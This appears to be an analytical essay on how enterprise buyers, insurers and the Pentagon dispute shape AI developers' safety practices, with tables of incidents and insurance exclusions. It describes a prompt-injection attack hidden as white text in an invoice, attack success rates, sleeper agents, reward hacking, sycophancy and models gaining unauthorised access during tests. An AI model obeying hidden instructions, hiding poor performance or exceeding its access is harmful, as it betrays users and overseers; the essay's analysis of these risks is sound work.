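|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Do you train on our data, and how long do you keep it? | Contract, SOC 2 report | No |
| Security | Who can reach our data? | SOC 2 report, security certificates | Seldom |
| Accuracy | How often are answers false? | Buyer's own trials | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Can a document make the agent disobey us? | Simulated attacks | Yes, from some developers |
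| Model behaviour | Will it deceive us or help criminals? | Supplier's policies and tests | Yes, but few buyers seem to require a score |

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports the firm's survey of 820 people in the first half of 2026. Of those surveyed, 55% were concerned about reliability and hallucinations, and 53% about privacy and security. The gap is too small to rank the two. "Reliability" could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to a chatbot that misquotes a fee.

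Developers advertise accuracy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that answers from the reasoning version were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those from its predecessor, o3. Buyers still have to run their own trials, because a bank, for example, can learn little from this figure about how accurately the model will answer questions on the bank's own products.

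### Hidden instructions in documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and one invoice includes white text on a white background telling the agent to email the last 20 invoices to an outside address. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions.

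Anthropic has made resistance to such attacks a selling point. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison based on attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5, and about 12% or 13% of the time against the strongest models from Google and OpenAI. With ten attempts, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose to about 34%. With 100 attempts, it rose to 63%, compared with about 90% for the two rivals.

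If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were lower, so the model seems to have resisted some kinds of attack however often the attacker tried. But an attacker who can send 100 invoices would still probably succeed at least once.

The results depend heavily on the task. In Anthropic's February 2026 report on the next model, Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a test of coding. When the model operated a computer by looking at its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 79% of the time, or 57% with extra safeguards. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these rates are not a guide to its current products. But because the rates vary so much with the task and the number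 of attempts, a buyer has reason to ask for the rate on its own kind of work, with repeated attempts.

Customers usually lose data or money when a prompt injection succeeds, so they have reason to pay for protection. It also helps that a developer can chart its results beside its competitors'.

### Selling alignment research to businesses

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated sales sheet from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applies the same approach to more abstract research. It describes "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions, as a source of data breaches and sabotage. It presents reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job, as a risk that software will hide poor performance from its owner. Anthropic promises customers "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower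 chances of regulatory fines".

The sheet does not show that the research reduced any of these losses. Much of the work it lists shows that a danger exists rather than removing it from a product. The customer stories describe more ordinary benefits. DoorDash, a delivery company, built a customer service system in eight weeks and cut development time by half, partly because Claude could limit hallucinations, prompt injection and abusive language. A manager at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, praised Claude for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" and for writing accurate code.

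The best evidence reviewed here comes from nCino, a company that sells software to banks. Its head of data and AI said that one of his first questions to suppliers was about their trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. He added that the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "blown our minds". Even in this customer statement, which Anthropic chose to publish, safety was only part of the reason for buying.

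According to its IPO filing, Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The company sells no advertising. Nearly 2,000 customers pay it at least $1 million a year, and 250 of those pay at least $10 million (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

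No single customer accounted for more than 10% of sales in that period, whereas in 2025 the two largest each accounted for 12%, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Nearly half of sales go through other companies' cloud services, mainly Amazon's and Google's, so these companies could pass on customers' complaints or demand changes themselves.

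In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents safety as part of its legal purpose, explaining that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows AI safety, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

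The filing also gives a rough idea of how much revenue Anthropic could lose by enforcing its usage policies, which is one of its safety measures. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has a commercial motive to stop distillation, even if it loses those sales.

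### Safety, coding or price

Demand for coding tools explains the growth in Anthropic's revenue better than the company's emphasis on safety does. Anthropic had stressed safety since its founding in 2021, yet it sold little in 2023. Its revenue rose almost twelvefold in 2025, the year it launched Claude Code, an agent that writes software. According to the investment site inter.capital, annualised revenue from Claude Code passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

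inter.capital also cites "independent" survey data that give Claude 42% to 54% of business coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. Those figures match two 2025 surveys by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. One covered 150 technical leaders, and the other, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* also mentions, covered 495 American decision-makers. Menlo has a financial interest in a high figure for Claude. Its surveys are still informative about motives, because an investor in Anthropic would have been glad to report that customers paid for safety, and Menlo instead found that they changed models mainly for better performance.

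Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but only about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models weaker than OpenAI's and partly to problems over data retention. Price also matters. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story about a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and quotes an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Many customers pay for what they use and can leave without breaking a long contract.

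Safety can still help a developer sell to businesses. inter.capital argues that Anthropic's legal structure and published research appeal to regulated industries, and nCino's account supports this. A bank may reject any supplier that fails its review, then choose among the rest on performance and price. In that case, a developer gains a great deal by passing the review but little by exceeding its requirements.

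Anthropic's reputation for safety is in dispute. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that improves itself. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it. Customers may not react to the accusation at all, because it concerns risks to humanity, which purchasing questionnaires barely cover.

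### When customers want less monitoring

In 2026, business customers' wish for privacy conflicted with Anthropic's efforts to detect misuse. Many customers demand zero data retention, a promise that the supplier will not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic wanted to keep these records for its powerful Fable models so that it could look for abuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that the company had seen cyberattacks by agents and the theft of customers' login details, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

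On 1 September 2026 it announced a compromise it had developed with more than 100 customers and the three largest cloud companies. The records needed to detect misuse will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Business customers clearly changed a safety measure here, since Anthropic names them as its partners in the design and no law explains the timing. The eventual result may be better than what either side first demanded, but in the meantime Anthropic has given up some of its ability to investigate misuse by the customers who qualify. Those customers gain privacy immediately, while outsiders bear some of the added risk.

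### The limits the Pentagon refused

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, went further and objected to limits on how it could use AI. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with it worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon running on classified military networks. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military work but wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

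Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy data about people's movements and browsing, and AI could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. It also feared that a supplier with its own limits on use might interfere during an operation. Anthropic denied that it could switch off or alter a model already running on the military's systems.

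There is a good case for the Pentagon's principle. A company that makes aircraft does not choose their missions, and few people would want every contractor to have a veto. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead, in late February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation bars the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

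Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

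The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also complains that it received no notice or chance to respond first. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

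### How rivals and other customers reacted

Anthropic's rivals took the business. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although it allowed all lawful uses. He later admitted it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Public criticism led OpenAI to add more explicit wording on surveillance, which was part of what Anthropic had asked for.

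Microsoft, which sells Claude and is a large defence contractor, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude for work unrelated to defence. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on the weekend after Trump's order.

Business customers were more nervous. Anthropic told the San Francisco court in March that more than 100 of them had contacted it with doubts, and that two financial companies would not complete deals worth about $80 million in total unless they could cancel at any time. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in court, but it gave investors similar warnings in October. Nolan reports that it told them customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

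Business customers had another reason to worry about depending on one supplier. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. After that, even a bank that supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon might want a second supplier.

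Most customers stayed, however. Axios cites data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, two months after the order. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and the entire $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of that quarter's revenue. There is no sign that customers left in large numbers because the company restricts its products, though sales might have grown even faster without the dispute, and demand for coding tools may have hidden some losses.

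Anthropic could thus afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, unlike a small developer that sold mostly to the military. Thompson (2026) is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. Anthropic's stance in the dispute brought it new users but also risked billions in sales to contractors, so profit is not an obvious motive.

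The two limits would mainly protect people other than the buyer, such as Americans under surveillance. An ordinary buyer that dislikes such a limit can only switch to another supplier. The Pentagon could also restrict what its contractors bought, so its opposition put far more revenue at risk. If other courts follow the appeals court's reasoning, developers may be penalized for more than written limits. A developer that can update a model, monitor its use or cut off an abusive customer has some influence over the model after the sale, and a government buyer could choose a supplier with less influence for that reason.

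## Insurers' AI exclusions and the new AI policies

A business customer can take a supplier's word that its model is safe, but an insurer that does so may have to pay claims when the model fails. Insurers therefore have their own reasons to find out how often an AI product fails and to charge more to cover one that fails often. A few insurers have begun to do this, but many more in the United States have prepared to exclude generative AI from their ordinary policies.

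### How insurance can reward safety

Suppose an insurer inspects a bank's chatbot and expects it to cause $1 million in claims a year. It offers cover for a premium of $1.2 million. For $150,000, the bank could add a program that checks each answer against its source, which would cut expected claims to $600,000. If the insurer then lowers the premium to $720,000, the bank saves $480,000, more than three times the cost of the program. If the insurer charges every bank of that size the same premium, the bank gains very little from adding it.

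An insurer can also refuse to cover the chatbot until the bank adds the check, leave the bank to pay the first part of every loss, or reject a claim if the bank has switched the check off. Some insurers have also paid for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares AI with fire in colonial Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin's insurance scheme rewarded safer building. The three writers have all worked for a company that sells AI insurance.

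All these measures have to outweigh moral hazard, or insurance will make products more dangerous.

### The exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers had not priced the risk or set conditions for it, and they worried that one faulty system could produce thousands of identical claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a camera system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices.

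The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American insurers build on. In January 2026 three optional exclusions for generative AI became available for general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages property. Insurance Journal (2026) describes what each removes:

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
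|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses such as text, images or code. A claim that an AI summary had defamed a local business would fall under either of the first two. Neither would apply to a claim like the one against Air Canada, because general liability insurance does not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. Companies insure against such losses with errors and omissions policies, which cover bad advice and faulty services.

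Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors and trustees. It removes coverage for claims over any use or development of AI, and for claims over a failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated.

Filings for AI exclusions increased quickly. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and every state except Minnesota had at least one. An insurer files separately in each state, so the number of insurers is much smaller. In *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, Phillips (2026) counted more than 60 insurance groups in November, not all of which have used the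 exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report in The Information that state commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an exclusion.

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often one cause among several and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others. A builder might use AI for only one cost estimate, but if that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could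 refuse the whole claim.

Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, replies that an insurer unable to exclude AI might refuse to insure a business at all. Competition may limit the exclusions, since a business can switch to an insurer that leaves them out. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium rather than exclude it.

### Policies that cover AI

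A small market in AI insurance already exists. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover since 2018 that pays when an AI tool falls short of the performance its maker guaranteed. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling a similar policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy pays if the system later performs much worse. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could qualify. Testudo, another start-up, focuses on lawsuits against companies that use generative AI.

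The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, insures AI agents. In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, whose software lets businesses build agents that talk to customers. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and false answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC presented it as the first insurance policy for an AI agent, though Munich Re had been insuring other kinds of AI for years.

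These policies reward safety mainly by denying cover to systems that fail the assessment. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* notes that specialist insurers test models to confirm that they are insurable. There is little public evidence that a system which passes comfortably costs less to insure than one that barely passes. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers and insurance staff, recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers use test scores and safeguards to set prices, which suggests that few do so yet. They also think that cover for a single business could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The AI policies on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers.

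AIUC ties its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1, which turns broader frameworks, such as the US government's guidance on AI risk, into requirements that an auditor can check. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC tests agents against the standard to find their weaknesses and estimate the risk. Companies including ElevenLabs have had their agents certified. Certification depends partly on how the agent behaves in testing, unlike the company-management certificates that many business customers request.

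Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require a company to take steps before it gets certified. But AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and it earns more when more companies pass. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid their fees. AIUC's founders answer that a lax certificate would cost them money, because claims on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. That answer is reasonable if AIUC, rather than other insurers, bears a large part of those losses.

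### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most detailed account of when insurance makes an industry safer. Cristian Trout works for AIUC but says the company did not fund the research.

Trout argues that without insurance, a company in an ideal market with perfect courts would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Real companies depart from this because of what he calls distortions. A company may have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, or may expect a government rescue. It may be racing a rival or close to running out of money. Rivals may copy its safety research without sharing the cost, and buyers may be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Managers may expect to leave before a rare accident happens, and founders may be overconfident.

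Moral hazard makes insured companies less careful, while the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions make them more careful. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger, and the distortions limit how large that reduction can be.

How much insurance adds to safety spending depends on how much the developer would spend without it. In an invented example, it would be best for society if a developer spent $10 million a year on testing for a certain danger, but the developer spends only $5 million because it is racing its rivals. Insurance makes an accident cheaper for the developer, so it cuts its spending to $3 million, an effect called moral hazard. The insurer then demands another $5 million of tests, which brings spending to $8 million, $3 million more than without insurance. If customers had already pushed the developer to spend $9.5 million, the insurer could add at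 most $0.5 million of useful testing, and might not even make up for the moral hazard.

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and how large they are, with examples from AI:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user suffers a minor loss after taking a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down systems at many companies | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

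He expects insurance to achieve little for routine product faults. Customers notice these faults, and a developer that fixed false answers would win business from its rivals, so it already has a strong reason to try. He expects the largest gain from insuring catastrophic harm to outsiders. Customers don't reward a developer for preventing such an accident, and the developer can't learn from experience because no such accident has happened. Its rivals would also suffer some of the damage to reputation.

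Insurers have some advantages here because they are used to estimating rare losses, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Studies of pollution insurance fit the theory. Cover for routine pollution sometimes made companies less careful, but cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

But Trout does not expect the market to insure AI catastrophes by itself. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. He proposes a law requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, ideally from a mutual, an insurer they would own together. The American nuclear industry has a mutual that uses safety inspections to set premiums. The industry created it only after the Three Mile Island accident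 in 1979, when the plants already had liability insurance from another insurer.

His employer could gain from a law that made AI insurance compulsory. But he argues that governments have little reason to intervene in insurance for routine product accidents, the kind AIUC sells, so his conclusions do not simply follow his employer's interests.

### Companies that could not pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In a hypothetical example from an essay in Noema, an AI system kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to prevent more deaths.

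Insurance can correct this up to a point. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1% risk of a serious accident each year. The table shows the average yearly cost, which is 1% of the loss. It assumes that the insurer measures the risk correctly, adds no profit margin and pays before the developer does.

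| Damage if the accident happens | Average yearly harm | Developer's yearly cost, uninsured | Yearly cost with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million | $250 million |

Without insurance, the developer would pay at most $50 million a year to remove the risk, however much damage the accident could do. With full cover for a $20 billion accident, it would pay a $200 million premium and would spend up to that amount on a safeguard that made the premium unnecessary. For a $100 billion accident, the developer would still ignore three-quarters of the harm even with the largest possible cover. A judgment-proof company also has no financial reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise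 fall on its victims.

Using mid-2025 figures, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion bill, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it if investors stayed calm. He put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, which is now out of date. The company took in more than five times that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, although revenue is not spare cash. He concludes that the race between developers is a bigger problem than their inability to pay damages, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in the bank.

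### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do what Trout hopes. They argue that cyber insurers have had more than two decades to make their customers safer and have largely failed.

Cyber insurers lacked data because most companies did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, surprised insurers, who responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

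They also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. So insurers mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, and two hospitals of the same size might pay the same even if one had much better security.

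Insurers even lost the chance to learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes preferred that nobody record which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff later obtained it. This reduced the customer's liability without making the next attack less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where companies rarely have to report failures and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

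Sharkey and Abraham are more hopeful in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. Cyber insurance began with small policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States, and they expect AI insurance to grow in the same way. This is a good reason to think businesses will be able to buy cover, but a large insurance market doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

AI insurers have an advantage over cyber insurers because they can put thousands of questions to a chatbot before insuring it and count the false answers, without waiting for claims. Trout and his co-authors want insurers to rely on such tests because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so records of past claims soon become obsolete. Tests work less well for attacks by criminals who adapt and for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

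The record of cyber insurance is stronger evidence against today's AI policies than against Trout's proposal. Several insurers now compete for many customers, as they did in cyber insurance, and each can lose business by inspecting too closely. A single mutual covering a handful of developers would not have that problem, and with billions of dollars at stake it could afford to employ its own engineers. Trout shares the worry about lawyers and wants stricter liability so that legal manoeuvres save insurers less money. But his mutual does not exist, and the developers have shown no sign of creating it.

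### Whether exclusions make companies safer

An exclusion leaves the company to bear the loss itself, which removes moral hazard. A large bank that knows it will have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may test it more carefully. Tech Policy Press argues that insurers' withdrawal of coverage could promote safety, noting that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became common after cyber insurers grew nervous.

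But that precedent is better evidence for conditions on cover than for exclusions. Cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication by requiring it of companies that wanted cover. A company with a generative AI exclusion in its policy gets no cover for AI losses, however carefully it tests its chatbot. It may respond by taking more care, but it may also use less AI or hope that nothing goes wrong. In a survey cited by Trout and his co-authors, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Slower adoption may prevent some accidents, but it does not improve the models.

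Companies can't easily buy the missing cover elsewhere. When insurers removed cyber losses from general policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But Rosanes reports that state-licensed insurers don't sell American building contractors a separate policy to replace the cover that the AI exclusions remove. Small contractors may not know that their policies have changed.

So far, the exclusions have mostly left losses uninsured. No company appears to have said publicly that an exclusion led it to add a safeguard, though the standard forms have been available for less than a year. The exclusions affect developers only indirectly, because they apply mostly to businesses that use AI and because the largest developers can afford to cover their own losses.

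AI exclusions may leave injured third parties worse off. Suppose a small contractor with $200,000 in assets relies on an AI-generated design, and part of a balcony falls on a passer-by, who wins $2 million in damages. Ordinary liability insurance might have paid the full amount. With the exclusion, the passer-by can recover at most $200,000, and the contractor had no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. An exclusion limited to designs that no engineer had checked would have given the contractor a reason to hire one, but the standard forms don't distinguish between checked and unchecked designs.

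## Which safety changes can be credited to commercial pressure

The table applies the five tests to the main cases. The tests are timing, the company's stated reason, what similar companies did, whether a law or regulator explains the change equally well, and whether the change lasted. "Strong" credit means the company probably would not have made the change when it did without commercial pressure. It doesn't mean the change made anyone much safer.

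| Case | Trigger | Delay | Change | Stated reason | Rival explanation | Did it last? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist posts | Under a day | Withdrawal | Coordinated attack | None obvious | Yes | Strong |
| YouTube, 2017 | Advertisers leave | Days | Ad controls, then payment thresholds | Advertisers' concerns | Second scandal, for later steps | Yes, for years | Strong |
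| Facebook, 2020 | Boycott | Days | Labels, ad rules, audit | Coming election | Politics | Partly | Partial |
| X, from 2022 | Advertisers leave | Weeks | Tools that move ads | Control for advertisers | None obvious | Unclear | Strong |
| Bing, 2023 | Newspaper column | One day | Cap on turns | Long chats confuse the model | Fault already known | Loosened within days | Strong |
| Azure OpenAI, 2023 | Customers fear copyright suits | About a year | Filters and tests tied to indemnity | Customers' concerns | White House initiative | Still in force in 2026 | Strong |
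| Air Canada, 2024 | Tribunal ruling | Days | Chatbot gone from website | None given | Old system due for replacement | Unclear | Partial |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Viral pictures | Days | Withdrawal, then new model | Tuning went too far | New model already planned | Six months; some limits stayed | Strong |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Viral errors | About a week | Limits on topics and sources | Odd questions, satire | Routine repairs | Apparently | Strong |
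| GPT-4o, 2025 | Users mock its flattery | Days | Rollback, new launch tests | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Staff's own worries | Mostly | Strong |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Same evening | Pause, new instructions | Outdated instruction | Launch of next model | Partly | Strong |
| OpenAI parental controls, 2025 | Suit over a death | Five weeks | Controls for linked accounts | Earlier plans | Regulators, Senate hearing | Yes, and expanded | Partial |
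| Character.AI, 2025 | Suits over deaths | A year | No open-ended chats for minors | Press, regulators, experts, parents | FTC inquiry, state law | No known reversal | Partial |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Mass undressing of people in photos | Two weeks | Paywall, filter, country blocks | Local law | Regulators | Only in part | Weak |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Public criticism | Days | Clearer limits on surveillance | Deal looked sloppy | Political criticism | Unclear | Partial |
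| Anthropic's records, 2026 | Customers want privacy | Unclear | Misuse records move to customers' storage | Customers' wishes | None obvious | Too early to tell | Strong |
| Insurers' exclusions, 2026 | Loss of cover | No change reported | None | None | None | Not applicable | Weak |

Commercial pressure gets strong credit in ten of the 17 cases, but the company replaced the model in only two of those, Gemini and GPT-4o. In most of the other eight, the company added a guardrail, withdrew a product or moved advertisements. Anthropic's change even reduced its monitoring of some customers for a time. Customer pressure can also undo a safety improvement. In August 2025, it led OpenAI to bring back the more flattering GPT-4o within a day.

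### The closest calls

OpenAI's parental controls can be credited only partly to commercial pressure. The Raine lawsuit probably sped up a feature the company had already planned, and political pressure on the whole industry is part of the reason the feature exists.

The lawsuits against Character.AI were probably not enough by themselves to make it exclude teenagers from open-ended chats, since it did so only a year after the first suit. That suit quickly led to milder measures, and the company reported hiring more safety engineers and new managers for safety and content policy. By the time it excluded teenagers, five months had passed since a judge let most of the Garcia case proceed, and the newest pressures were the FTC inquiry and California's law.

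Microsoft's rivals offered similar indemnities within months, which strengthens the commercial explanation for its copyright filters. The filters seem at first to fail the comparison test, because a change made by a whole industry often has a political or technical cause. But the most likely common cause here was competition for the same nervous customers.

Grok's image restrictions can be credited only weakly to commercial pressure, because they followed the law of each country. A 2023 case shows a regulator's influence with little else involved. After a data breach, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after correcting several violations.

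### Alignment training before the scandals

Companies developed alignment training before all of these chatbot scandals except Tay. Its best-known method, in which people compare a model's outputs, began as research on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then used it on GPT-3, a language model that often ignored instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, using methods that should also work on more capable future systems.

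To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers, mostly for prompts that customers had submitted. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was also given examples of the task. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

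A company with no interest in safety would still have wanted these results. The gains in safety were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. It also followed most harmful instructions, and when prompted to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI left the problem of training models to refuse such requests to later research.

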